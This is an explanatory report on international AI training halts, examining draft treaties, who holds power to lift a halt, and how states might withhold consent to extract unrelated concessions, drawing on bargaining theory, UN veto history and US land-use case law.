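# Withholding the End of an AI Halt as Leverage for Unrelated Demands

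## AI halts and the decision to end them

An AI halt is an agreed or imposed stop on training AI systems above some limit, or on releasing them. People who propose one expect more capable systems to bring dangers nobody yet knows how to control, including human extinction, and expect that a company or country that stopped alone would mostly give its rivals the lead. As of December 2026 no halt treaty exists, though there are a few drafts and a larger number of statements in favour of having the option. Most of this writing is about how to start and police a halt, and much less is about how to end one. Under some of the drafts, ending a halt would require the consent of particular states, and those states could ask for something in return.

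Interest in an AI halt grew in 2026. On June 4 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a post called "When AI Builds Itself". Scientific American reported that the company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its terms, which would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. Anthropic also saw a need for rules on what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune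 (2026) describes as a request for government help in building the tools for a slowdown. Governments have gone less far, though the United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

### What a halt restricts, and what sets it off

In training, a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The amount of training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out. A threshold is a number of operations above which different rules apply.

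Limiting computation is an indirect way to limit danger, as its supporters know. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals, explains that they use this measure mainly because more computation tends to produce more capable models, and because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. The thresholds in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference that suggests how unsettled the number is.

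*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task, as a probable cause of human extinction. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took roughly 3×10²⁴ operations, so the cap is below what developers had already used.

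AI capability can still rise under a fixed cap on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a permitted run would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computation. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets officials change the thresholds. Some changes would lower the thresholds only to keep the halt as strict as it was at the start.

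The trigger is the event that starts a halt. In the MIRI agreement, it is the treaty's entry into force; in other designs, it is a sign of danger. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers pause whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, would pause related work, and everyone would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In November 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory applied the same idea to states in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Signatories would promise to halt unsafe training once AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control.

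A halt that begins only when a warning sign appears requires less of governments at the outset. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that the halt must come before anyone has trained a system that has it. The conditional design is still useful for deciding when to end a halt, because the test that triggered it can be run again. Its usefulness depends on how good the tests are. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so there could still be disagreement about whether to resume after a system passed.

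### Conditions for lifting

Most proposals envision an end to the halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the one work devoted mainly to how such agreements should end, attributes this to the benefits that broad restrictions forgo. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft gives up useful capabilities and the American technological lead, and burdens industry and financial markets. They want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. A public statement of late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Some disagree, and Finke cites Anthony Aguirre for the view that humanity should never build certain levels of AI, which would make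 the ban on them permanent.

Finke also distinguishes relaxation conditions from termination conditions. Meeting a relaxation condition is supposed to loosen the halt, for example by raising the cap, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement for good. With a limit on computation, the two differ little, since a high enough cap is equivalent to no cap, and Finke expects a series of gradual increases. The lifting decision, the act that ends or loosens a halt and lets the stopped activity resume, might therefore come up many times under one treaty.

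What would the conditions be? Scher and colleagues call the details open to debate and suggest these:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) with a record of solving its problems over a period of years;
- settled agreement among experts that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
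- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

They add that world leaders may want progress on unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse before they let training resume.

None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and it is unclear how many years make a record or whose agreement counts. Finke describes a trade-off between accuracy (whether a condition tracks the real risk) and verifiability (whether everyone can see that it has been met), and grades progress in safety research and social preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. A condition also has to withstand pressure from people who want a particular answer. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it only on paper. Finke notes the opposite danger, that an actor may spend resources on keeping the limits in place after AI has become safe. A condition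 can itself create such an actor. If the agreement could end only once a certain state had joined the global project, that state would have considerable influence over whether the agreement ended.

Meeting the conditions would not by itself lift the halt. Scher and colleagues list the conditions in the discussion that precedes the draft agreement, but the draft's articles on revision and duration do not repeat them, and the agreement has unlimited duration. Even if every expert agreed that the conditions had been met, training above the cap would stay illegal until some body acted to allow it.

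### Who lifts

The MIRI agreement sets up an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work, but either member can veto its decisions. The council's own decisions need consensus, so existing arrangements stay in place until the members agree to change them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds as this draft and much of the same wording. But it sets up a different governing structure, in which an international agency answers to a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms.

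| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | The agency approves; 30 days without a reply count as approval, but the agency can extend the period repeatedly |
| Resume a run paused over worrying behaviour | The technical body, when it deems the run safe, subject to either member's veto | The agency, when it deems the run safe |
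| Exempt a safe activity, such as medical technology, from the cap | The technical body, subject to either member's veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Raise the cap for everyone | The technical body proposes; either member can block | The agency's secretariat proposes; a majority of the council decides |
| Amend the agreement | Consensus of the council | No party objects |

Both drafts let the Director-General change a threshold at once where inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This suits tightening more than loosening, because a delay in raising a cap will seldom pose a security risk. A Director-General who wanted to loosen the halt would probably need the council's approval first. In the MIRI version, a single member can also end an urgent tightening by withholding approval until the thirty days run out. The veto can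 therefore stop changes in either direction, but it favors members who want to keep the existing cap, because the treaty itself sets it and a deadlocked council leaves it unchanged.

Scher and colleagues count the need for consensus in the draft's favour because it makes the draft resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. They are right if the main danger is that impatient governments lift the halt too early. But the same rule would also delay lifting the halt when everybody had good reason to want it lifted.

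When all fifteen council members attend, eight votes are enough to raise the cap, and neither Washington nor Beijing can prevent it alone. The draft requires the council to seek consensus first, but only for 24 hours. Ending the treaty would take an amendment, which any party can defeat by objecting. A majority might get around this by raising the cap until it no longer restrained anyone. But the draft reserves "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of its articles for the amendment procedure, and a state that disliked a large increase would surely argue that it was one. Nobody has used either set of rules, so all of this is inference from the texts.

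In the fuller version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues published in March 2025, the national institutes would set and revise the threshold and test models during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure that its development paused. This pause would apply to a single model, whereas the other two drafts stop a whole class of training. The listed provisions have no separate rule for lifting the pause. Presumably it would end once the institutes were convinced that the risk had become acceptable, since that is the standard every model has to meet. But the provisions do not specify what happens if the American institute is convinced and its Chinese counterpart is not. Scholefield and colleagues observe only that the institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results.

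### Older treaties offer little to copy

Drafters who wanted to write criteria for ending a halt into its text would find no precedent in the eight treaty regimes Finke examined. None sets out criteria that would end the whole agreement once they were met. The treaties deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the goal is reached, and a few set a fixed or minimum term. Six of the regimes limit weapons: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The other two protect the environment: the Paris Agreement on greenhouse gases, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol.

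The finding comes from eight regimes chosen for their similarity to an AI agreement, not from a survey of treaty law. It is also less surprising than it first looks, because the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never planned to resume making biological weapons once it was safe. An AI halt is unusual among these regimes because most of its supporters want the forbidden activity to resume. Finke proposes a fixed term during which a new organisation would write the conditions for ending the halt, but the parties would still have to agree to them.

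Ending a halt would probably depend on somebody's vote, and votes can be traded. This report is about one narrow practice, in which a state with no remaining safety objections still refuses to consent to lifting the halt until it gets something unrelated to the danger.

In a hypothetical case, two states have capped AI training at 10²⁴ operations for six years, and the cap can change only by consensus. Their technical body reports that the conditions for relaxing the cap have been met and proposes raising it to 10²⁶. Scientists in both governments agree that training at that scale is safe. One government then tells the other that it will vote in favour once the other drops its tariff on electric cars. The other government keeps the tariff, so the council doesn't reach consensus and the cap remains at 10²⁴.

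## Power to block the end of a halt

The government that wanted the car tariff gone had blocking power, the ability of one party to prevent a decision by withholding its consent. A consensus rule gives this power to every member of a council, while other rules give it to only a few. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can defeat a resolution by voting against it, even though the council needs only nine of its fifteen votes to pass one.

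A veto can block the end of an existing measure as well as the start of a new one. Once the UN Security Council has imposed sanctions, for example, a permanent member can stop it from changing or ending them. The international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. The term here covers any blocking power used to keep an existing measure in force, whatever the blocker's reason. Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, applied it to Iraq, where each permanent member could judge for itself whether the conditions for lifting sanctions had been met.

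### Why the default matters

The effect of a veto over an AI halt depends on the default, meaning what happens if the deciding body agrees on nothing. If a state blocks the start of a halt, everyone remains free to train, and the states that wanted a halt can still stop among themselves. Once a halt is in force, a state that refuses to end it keeps everyone bound by it. That state needs no allies and no new decision, and if nobody calls a vote, it doesn't even have to vote against ending the halt.

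*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) examines the consequences of requiring unanimity in West German federalism and the European Community. Economists had tended to favour unanimity on the grounds that a decision everyone accepts should leave nobody worse off. Scharpf answered that this holds when a group first forms, because members who fail to agree can then each act alone. In an existing arrangement that members cannot easily leave, failing to agree keeps the old policy in place. That policy can outlive the circumstances that justified it as long as one member still prefers it. Under the consensus rule in the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep a halt in place this way.

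The Community's farm policy was one of Scharpf's main cases. It guaranteed high prices, which encouraged farmers to overproduce, and by the early 1980s Britain and, less firmly, West Germany wanted to restrain the spending. They gained leverage in 1984 because the Community was running out of money, and raising its revenue also required unanimity. This led to fairly permissive milk quotas and some cuts to border subsidies. A state that wanted an AI halt lifted might gain similar leverage if the treaty body's budget needed its consent, though withholding that consent would be risky because it could leave the inspectors without money.

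An ordinary veto can also be used to win concessions. West Germany's federal government needed the agreement of the Länder, the country's states, for many of its programmes, and Scharpf found that it often gained their support by making lasting improvements to their finances and powers. The federal share of total revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1983. But a government that finds such demands excessive can drop its proposal and be no worse off than before, whereas a country that gives up on lifting a halt must keep living under it.

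### What a veto over lifting is worth

Suppose a halt binds two states, A and B, and continues until both agree to lift it. Both believe resuming is safe. Resuming is worth 10 a month to A, which has the stronger AI companies, and 2 a month to B. The numbers are illustrative, and only their proportions matter.

If both states agreed to resume, A would gain 10 a month and B would gain 2. But B can refuse until A makes a side payment, either money or a favour such as a tariff cut. Together they gain 12 a month from resuming and nothing while the halt lasts. If they divide the 12 equally, each ends up with 6, so A pays B 4 a month, even though B would gain from resuming without the payment.

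Now suppose that B is behind in the race and would lose 2 a month from resumption because A's lead would grow. The joint gain falls to 8, so an equal division gives each state 4. A then has to pay B 6, which covers B's loss of 2 and leaves it a profit of 4. The payment is larger than before, but B's net gain is smaller.

In general, if resumption is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, A pays B (*a* − *b*)/2 under equal division, so the payment grows as B values resumption less. When *a* is 10, A would pay 2 if resumption were worth 6 to B, and nothing if it were worth 10. If B stood to lose more than 10 from resumption, A would not be willing to pay enough to secure B's agreement.

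The example assumes that each state knows what resumption is worth to the other, that B gains as much from a concession as A loses, and that neither state can leave the treaty. It also assumes that the deal will hold, which is doubtful because B loses its leverage once the halt ends, and A could then restore the tariff. B might therefore prefer to raise the cap in stages, so that it always had a veto over the next increase.

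Equal division needs a defence too, and Rasmusen (2020) traces it to two arguments. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash derived it from general conditions that a reasonable bargain should satisfy. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived it from a model of haggling, in which the two sides divide equally only if they are equally willing to wait.

Before the halt, A could train without B's consent. Once A joined, it needed that consent to resume, and B could demand something in return. This is a form of hold-up, in which one party extracts better terms from a partner who is already committed and cannot easily leave. A state that expects hold-up may decline to commit. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, argues that fear of hold-up is a central reason states fail to cooperate, since they pass up productive investments that would give another state a means of extracting political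 concessions.

Carnegie's evidence comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Membership increased trade most between politically dissimilar states and also increased investment in fixed capital. This is what one would expect if the WTO made hold-up harder by helping to enforce agreements. A halt treaty would also help to enforce an agreement, but requiring consensus to lift the halt would give its members a new means of hold-up. That could discourage the leading AI state from signing, or lead it to sign while keeping its chips and research teams ready for a quick exit.

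### Patience

In Rubinstein's model, one side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer. The two sides can trade offers without limit, but each round of delay makes any agreement worth less. A bargainer therefore accepts an offer that is at least as good as what it could expect by waiting one more round, and the side that loses less by waiting can insist on more.

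Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give the exact division. It depends on the two discount rates, the rates at which a future benefit loses value to each side with delay. When offers follow one another quickly, each side's share of the joint gain approaches the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two:

B's share = *r*<sub>A</sub> / (*r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>)

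In the earlier version, resumption is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, a total of 12. If A discounts the future at 3 per cent a month and B at 1 per cent, B's share is three quarters of the total, or 9, so A pays it 7. If the rates are reversed, B's share is 3 and A pays only 1. If B's discount rate were five times A's, B would extract nothing, because its share would be the 2 that it gets from resumption anyway.

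Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, observes that poverty makes a bargainer impatient and reserves make one more patient. Margaret Thatcher's government, for example, had the British coal board build up a year's stock of coal before its confrontation with the miners' union. By the same reasoning, under an AI halt, a government whose companies were paying for idle data centres would be in more of a hurry to end the halt than one with few data centres to fill. An approaching election could affect a government's patience as much.

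A bargainer is also in less of a hurry if it is comfortable while the disagreement lasts. Muthoo's example is a woman who can hold out for a better price because she enjoys living in the house she is selling. The state that is behind in the AI race is in a similar position, because its rival cannot pull further ahead while the halt lasts.

The formula assumes perfectly rational bargainers, but people in experiments behave somewhat differently. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning influenced the results, as did rational calculation. Players tended to reject unfair offers. A government asked to hand over nine twelfths of the gain might well refuse too, especially if its voters knew of the demand.

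The two sides in Rubinstein's model also agree at once. If that happened in a halt, the reverse veto would change who paid whom but would never prolong the halt. There are reasons to expect delay in practice, however. Muthoo points out that B may know things that A does not, such as how much the halt is hurting B. B would claim that it could wait forever whether or not this was true, so A has little reason to believe it, and B may have to refuse for months to convince A. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that delay is possible even when both sides know everything, if they keep affecting each other's payoffs while they disagree, as two governments in a trade dispute would.

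### More than one veto holder

Each additional state with a veto can ask for something. Suppose A needs the consent of four other states, as a permanent member of the Security Council does, and resumption is worth 2 a month to each of them. Together with A's own gain of 10, the joint gain is 18. An equal division gives each of the five states 3.6, so A pays the other four 1.6 each, or 6.4 in total, compared with 4 when it faced only B. Rasmusen's model supports an equal division among any number of bargainers, but he notes that no model of bargaining among more than two parties has become standard.

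In that calculation, the states settle everything in one negotiation. The outcome is worse if each state makes its demands separately. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, imagine a car park whose users must buy a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another. When one seller raises its price, some motorists stay away and both sellers lose revenue from them. Each seller considers only its own loss, so both charge more than would maximize their combined revenue.

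Their results are simple if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The table gives the total price as a fraction of the most any driver would pay, and parking use as a fraction of its level if parking were free.

| Permits required | Total price | Use | Sellers' combined revenue, compared with one seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 89% |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 56% |

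As the number of sellers grows, use falls towards zero, even though everyone would gain from more of it.

Buchanan and Yoon's car park model fits a long series of decisions to raise the cap better than a single vote to end a halt. Some increases would be worth much more than others. If every veto holder expected a favour for each yes, the less valuable increases would not be worth the combined favours, and nobody would pursue them. With five veto holders, only the most valuable sixth of the increases would go through. This probably overstates the problem, because Buchanan and Yoon assume that the sellers cannot coordinate, whereas council members talk to each other constantly. Blockers who coordinated would demand fewer favours for each increase and gain more overall.

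### When the threat fails

A state can refuse to lift a halt, but it may lose more by refusing than the concession is worth. Suppose B demands a tariff cut worth 1 a month to B and costing A the same, and both governments look two years ahead. Resumption is again worth 10 a month to A and 2 to B. If B consented at once without the tariff cut, it would get 2 a month for 24 months, or 48. If it held out and won, it would get 3 a month for the remaining time, so eight months of refusal would cancel its gain. A would lose by resisting for more than about two and a half months, even if B then dropped the demand. B can hold out longer, so A has good reason to give in early.

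If resumption is instead worth 20 a month to B, the tariff cut would offset B's losses from only about five weeks of refusal, and A could hold out longer than that. A government that badly wanted the halt lifted would be foolish to delay resumption for a small trade concession, and its rival would know this.

Binmore and colleagues write that an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the threatening party's interest. In the version where resumption gives B 2 a month, a vow never to lift the halt without the tariff cut is bombast, because B prefers 2 a month to nothing. B can still credibly refuse today's offer in the hope of a better one. If resumption would instead leave B worse off by 2 a month, even the vow is credible, because B would rather keep the halt. States that are content with the halt are therefore best placed to use a reverse veto,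 and in an AI race these are likely to be the states that are behind.

A government can also make an empty threat more credible by making it harder for itself to back down. Muthoo describes governments that stir up public opinion before a negotiation so that they have little room to make concessions. The tactic is dangerous when both sides use it. If one government has promised voters that the tariff will go and the other has promised that it will stay, the cap may remain where it is even though both would gain from raising it.

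### Withdrawal, refusal to join and honest doubt

When one state blocks the end of a halt, every state stays bound except any that withdraws from the treaty. In the example, B blocks the end of the halt and A has a reason to leave. Suppose A could withdraw and train alone, and that this would be worth 5 a month to it after allowing for sanctions and other retaliation. In the first version of the example, A gets 6 from its deal with B, so its threat to leave would not be credible and the deal stays the same. In the second, A gets only 4, so B must lower its demand from 6 to 5 to keep A in.

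Under what Muthoo calls the outside option principle, an alternative improves a bargainer's terms only if it is better than the deal already on offer. Laboratory results in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) favoured this principle over the older practice of treating the alternative as the starting point for dividing the gains, which implies that even a poor alternative changes the deal.

An easy exit would limit what a party could extract by blocking the end of the halt. It would also weaken the halt, since a state could use the same exit to resume training before it was safe.

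B might also threaten to withdraw and so end the halt too early, but this would frighten other states only while they still wanted the halt to continue. Once they all wanted to resume, B's withdrawal would remove the obstacle.

Refusing to join is a third way to obtain concessions. Scharpf notes that states with no interest in a joint policy will stay out unless others offer them side payments. West Germany, for instance, accepted the Community's farm policy in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, which favoured its exports. A state invited into an AI halt could likewise ask for a trade agreement before it signed. The agreement would compensate it for giving up its own freedom to train, which it would keep if the talks failed. A state with a reverse veto, by contrast, demands concessions for letting other states regain the freedom they gave up when they joined.

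Sincere disagreement is harder to separate from hold-up, because both look the same in the council's records. A government may vote against lifting a halt because it believes that resuming would be dangerous. It is then using a reverse veto, perhaps just as the treaty's drafters intended. If it expects resuming to cause it harm worth 30 a month, A could never compensate it out of a gain of 10, so the way to change its vote is to show it better evidence.

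Offering a payment and seeing whether the vote changes may not tell the two apart, because a government that sees a small risk could honestly accept compensation for bearing it, just as B did for falling further behind. The arithmetic is the same whether B's loss of 2 comes from the race or from the chance of an accident. Technical findings may not settle the matter either. In the dispute over Iraq, according to Graham-Brown, the chief weapons inspector reported that monitoring was in place but questioned whether Iraq had fully disclosed its past programmes, and both sides in the Council argued that his findings supported their positions.

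## What makes a demand unrelated

An unrelated demand is one that, if met, would not affect the danger that led states to impose an AI halt. A government that refuses to lift the halt until car tariffs are lowered is making an unrelated demand. A demand for more access for inspectors is related, because that access would make resumption safer. People will disagree about demands for computer chips or a share of what AI earns. Courts have drawn similar lines in different places, in cases where a UN member demanded something in return for its vote and where officials asked for land in return for a building permit.

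### Kinds of issue linkage

In issue linkage, a state makes agreement on one matter depend on concessions in another. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, distinguished linkage that one state forces on another, by coercion or by threat, from mutual linkage. Mutual linkage suits two states that would each do better by tying their choices together than by acting independently. For instance, one state might refuse to cut a tariff and the other might refuse to share its safety tests, even though both would gain from exchanging these concessions.

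Stein compares linkage by threat to blackmail, and notes that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether the threatened act can be undone. Unlike a kidnapper who kills a hostage, a state that refuses to lift a halt can change its vote at the next meeting, so it risks fairly little by refusing.

Whether a demand is related depends largely on how the two issues are connected. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, distinguishes tactical from substantive linkage, and *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a review of later research, keeps the distinction. In tactical linkage, negotiators join intellectually unconnected issues to gain leverage. The Nixon administration did this around 1970, when it tied the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945, to limits on Japan's textile exports. In substantive linkage, negotiators join two issues because they share an understanding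 of how one affects the other. A state that wants inspectors in place before the cap on training rises is making a substantive link if others accept that inspectors would reduce the danger.

That proviso causes trouble because, as Haas concedes, experts often disagree and fit their account of the facts to whatever goal they favour. Experts did agree about nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s, but partly because the dissenters were few and had no place in policy-making. AI safety has no such consensus, so two governments could disagree about whether a demand bears on the danger, each with the support of respectable scientists. How issues should be grouped is also open to dispute. Haas thought that the countries negotiating the Law of the Sea had packaged their issues prematurely, since ocean resources had little in common except their location on or under water. A blog post, *Issue linkage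 in the Law of the Sea* (2011), calls his view flatly wrong.

*Linkages* (Leebron, 2002) summarises a different division, which the political scientist Kenneth Oye proposed in 1992. A state may link two issues by explanation, exchange or extortion. Explanation means pointing out a connection that already exists, while exchange and extortion create one. The link is extortion rather than exchange if the state making the demand would be better off cooperating on the first issue whatever happened on the other.

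In the earlier example of states A and B, suppose B demands a tariff cut in return for consenting to resumption. If B would gain 2 a month from resumption, it would benefit from consenting even without the cut, so its demand is extortion. If B would lose 2 a month from resumption, the same demand is exchange. The tariff is equally unrelated to AI safety in both cases. Extortion can also involve a related demand, as when a state that would gain from lifting the halt today holds out for more inspectors than it needs. Oye's categories therefore help to show who is exploiting whom, but not whether a demand is related.

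Leebron doubts that even this is clear-cut, because the line between exchange and extortion depends on the parties' preferences and on the status quo. If the AI halt is the status quo, B is trading its consent to a change, but if the status quo is the years before the halt, B is demanding something in return for a freedom that A used to have.

### Disguised linkage

Disguised linkage is linkage that a state presents as a doubt about safety or compliance. For example, a state that wants a tariff cut can call the safety evidence incomplete and vote against lifting the halt, without mentioning tariffs in the council, and tell the other government in private what would change its mind. In Oye's terms, the state is presenting exchange or extortion as explanation.

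A Chinese veto in February 1999 is a likely example. UN troops were in Macedonia to keep the Balkan wars from spreading there, and the Security Council was deciding whether to extend their mandate. A month earlier, Macedonia had opened diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. China vetoed the extension, saying Macedonia was stable and no longer needed the troops. Macedonia blamed "bilateral considerations", and Canada made a similar complaint. China replied that every state had a sovereign right to decide an issue on its merits.

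White (2004), in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, treats Taiwan as the real reason for China's veto and calls the result disastrous, because violence spilled over from Kosovo and NATO had to send troops in 2001. But China's stated reason, that conditions were stable enough, was not absurd in early 1999, when Macedonia was at peace. This was an ordinary veto, since the mission would end unless the Council renewed it. A state that wanted to keep a halt in place could make the reverse argument, that conditions were not yet stable enough to end it.

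Uncertainty about safety helps such a state hide its motive. Suppose one council member in five wants a favour and will claim to have doubts whatever the evidence shows, while the rest vote honestly. If the evidence is so mixed that an honest government would refuse half the time, favour-seekers account for only a third of all refusals. If the evidence is so clear that an honest government would refuse one time in twenty, they account for 83 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a refusal reveals much more about a government's motives when the evidence is good. The evidence on AI is closer to the first case, because current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

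Other governments can test the reason a state gives by checking whether the state acts on it elsewhere. In trade law, for example, Leebron notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country restrict imports to protect health only if the restriction is necessary and is not a "disguised restriction on international trade". In 1990 a panel ruled against Thailand, which kept out foreign cigarettes on health grounds while its state monopoly went on selling Thai ones. A government would deserve the same suspicion if it called training at 10²⁶ operations too dangerous for anyone while seeking an exemption for its own run of that size. This test would not catch a government careful enough to avoid such inconsistencies.

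### A closed list: admission to the United Nations

One way to settle what counts as related is to list the only permissible grounds. The UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept its obligations and that the organisation judges able and willing to carry them out. An applicant needs a recommendation from the Security Council, so any permanent member can block its admission.

In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to vote to admit Italy and Finland to the United Nations unless the Security Council also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, which were in the Soviet sphere. It did not argue that either country was unqualified. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member that agreed an applicant met the Charter's conditions could still make its vote depend on something else, such as the admission of other states.

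The Court answered no in May 1948, by nine votes to six. It found five conditions in the Charter: an applicant had to be a state, be peace-loving, accept the obligations of membership, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so. The Court read this list as complete, reasoning that if members could add their own conditions, their discretion would be practically unlimited. The Soviet condition failed because it concerned other countries rather than the applicant's qualifications. In a passage that White quotes, the Court held that the political character of an organ such as the Security Council "cannot release it from the observance of the treaty provisions".

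The Court left two gaps. Members could still consider any fact that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with one of the five conditions, and a condition such as being peace-loving is broad enough to cover many facts. The Court also declined to examine why members voted as they did, because nobody can control the reasons in a voter's mind. Its answer therefore applied only to a state that admitted the conditions were met and then demanded something else in return for its vote. The Soviet Union could have cast the same vote by merely questioning whether Italy was peace-loving. A closed list of conditions with no check on motives gives states a reason to hide the link between their votes and their other demands.

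Six judges disagreed with the answer. Four of them, Basdevant, Winiarski, McNair and Read, argued jointly that the Charter set only minimum qualifications, which every applicant needed but which did not entitle it to a yes vote. They thought admitting a member was a political decision, and that the political bodies the Charter assigned it to could weigh political considerations as long as they acted in good faith and respected the Charter's purposes.

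An AI halt would raise the same question. If the technical body finds that the relaxation conditions have been met, must council members vote to raise the cap, or are they only permitted to? Under the majority's reasoning, a member that accepts the finding could not demand anything further. Under the dissenters' reasoning, it could still consider its wider interests, and demanding a tariff cut would be improper only if it showed bad faith or went against the treaty's aims. Both readings would remain open if a halt treaty listed the conditions but did not specify whether members must vote to raise the cap once they are met.

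The 1948 opinion was only advisory, and the deadlock continued. In 1950 the Court advised that the Assembly could not admit a state without the Council's recommendation, so the Assembly could not get around the veto. Five years later the members settled the matter with the kind of bargain the 1948 opinion had ruled out. They planned to admit 18 states together, some friendly to the West, some to the Soviet Union and some to neither, and the Assembly backed the idea by 52 votes to 2. The government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union responded by blocking Japan. The remaining 16 joined on December 14, 1955, including all five countries in the original dispute.

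Italy had waited eight years, and the law had been clear for seven of them. The law didn't stop the linkage or shorten the wait by much, because no one could make a permanent member change its vote. The ruling did give other governments an agreed name for what the Soviet Union was doing, which may have embarrassed it a little, but most of those governments eventually joined in the linkage.

### A connection to the harm: building permits

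American courts have taken another approach in cases where officials grant a building permit only if the property owner hands over land or money. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, so the Supreme Court has had to decide when such a demand is a fair condition and when it is a way of getting property for free.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their strip of beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, which would discourage people from visiting the shore. The Supreme Court ruled for the Nollans, five to four. The commission could have refused the permit to protect the view, so it could also have set a condition that protected it, such as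 a lower roof or a public viewing spot on the Nollans' land. But a right to walk along the beach would not improve the view from the road. The Court required an "essential nexus" between the condition and the purpose of the restriction. Without one, Justice Scalia wrote, quoting a New Hampshire court, a building restriction was "an out-and-out plan of extortion".

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing and electrical supply store in Oregon. The city asked for about a tenth of her land for a public greenway along a creek and a cycle path. These demands were connected to her plans, since a bigger store and car park would mean more runoff and more traffic. But the Court also required the city to show "rough proportionality" between the demands and the effects of the building. Tigard had not explained why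 preventing floods required a public greenway rather than just land that Dolan left unbuilt, and it had found only that the cycle path could offset some of the extra traffic.

Under these two rules, a state could refuse to lift a halt until inspectors had access to its rival's data centres, because hidden training is part of the danger. But it would have to justify asking for access to every military base.

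In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida and offered to preserve about 11 more. The district told him to build on only one acre or pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and it denied the permit when he refused. The Court held that the earlier rules covered demands for money and applied even though Koontz had given nothing up. A rule about AI halts would also need to cover rejected demands, because the halt continues even when the other government rejects an unrelated demand and concedes nothing.

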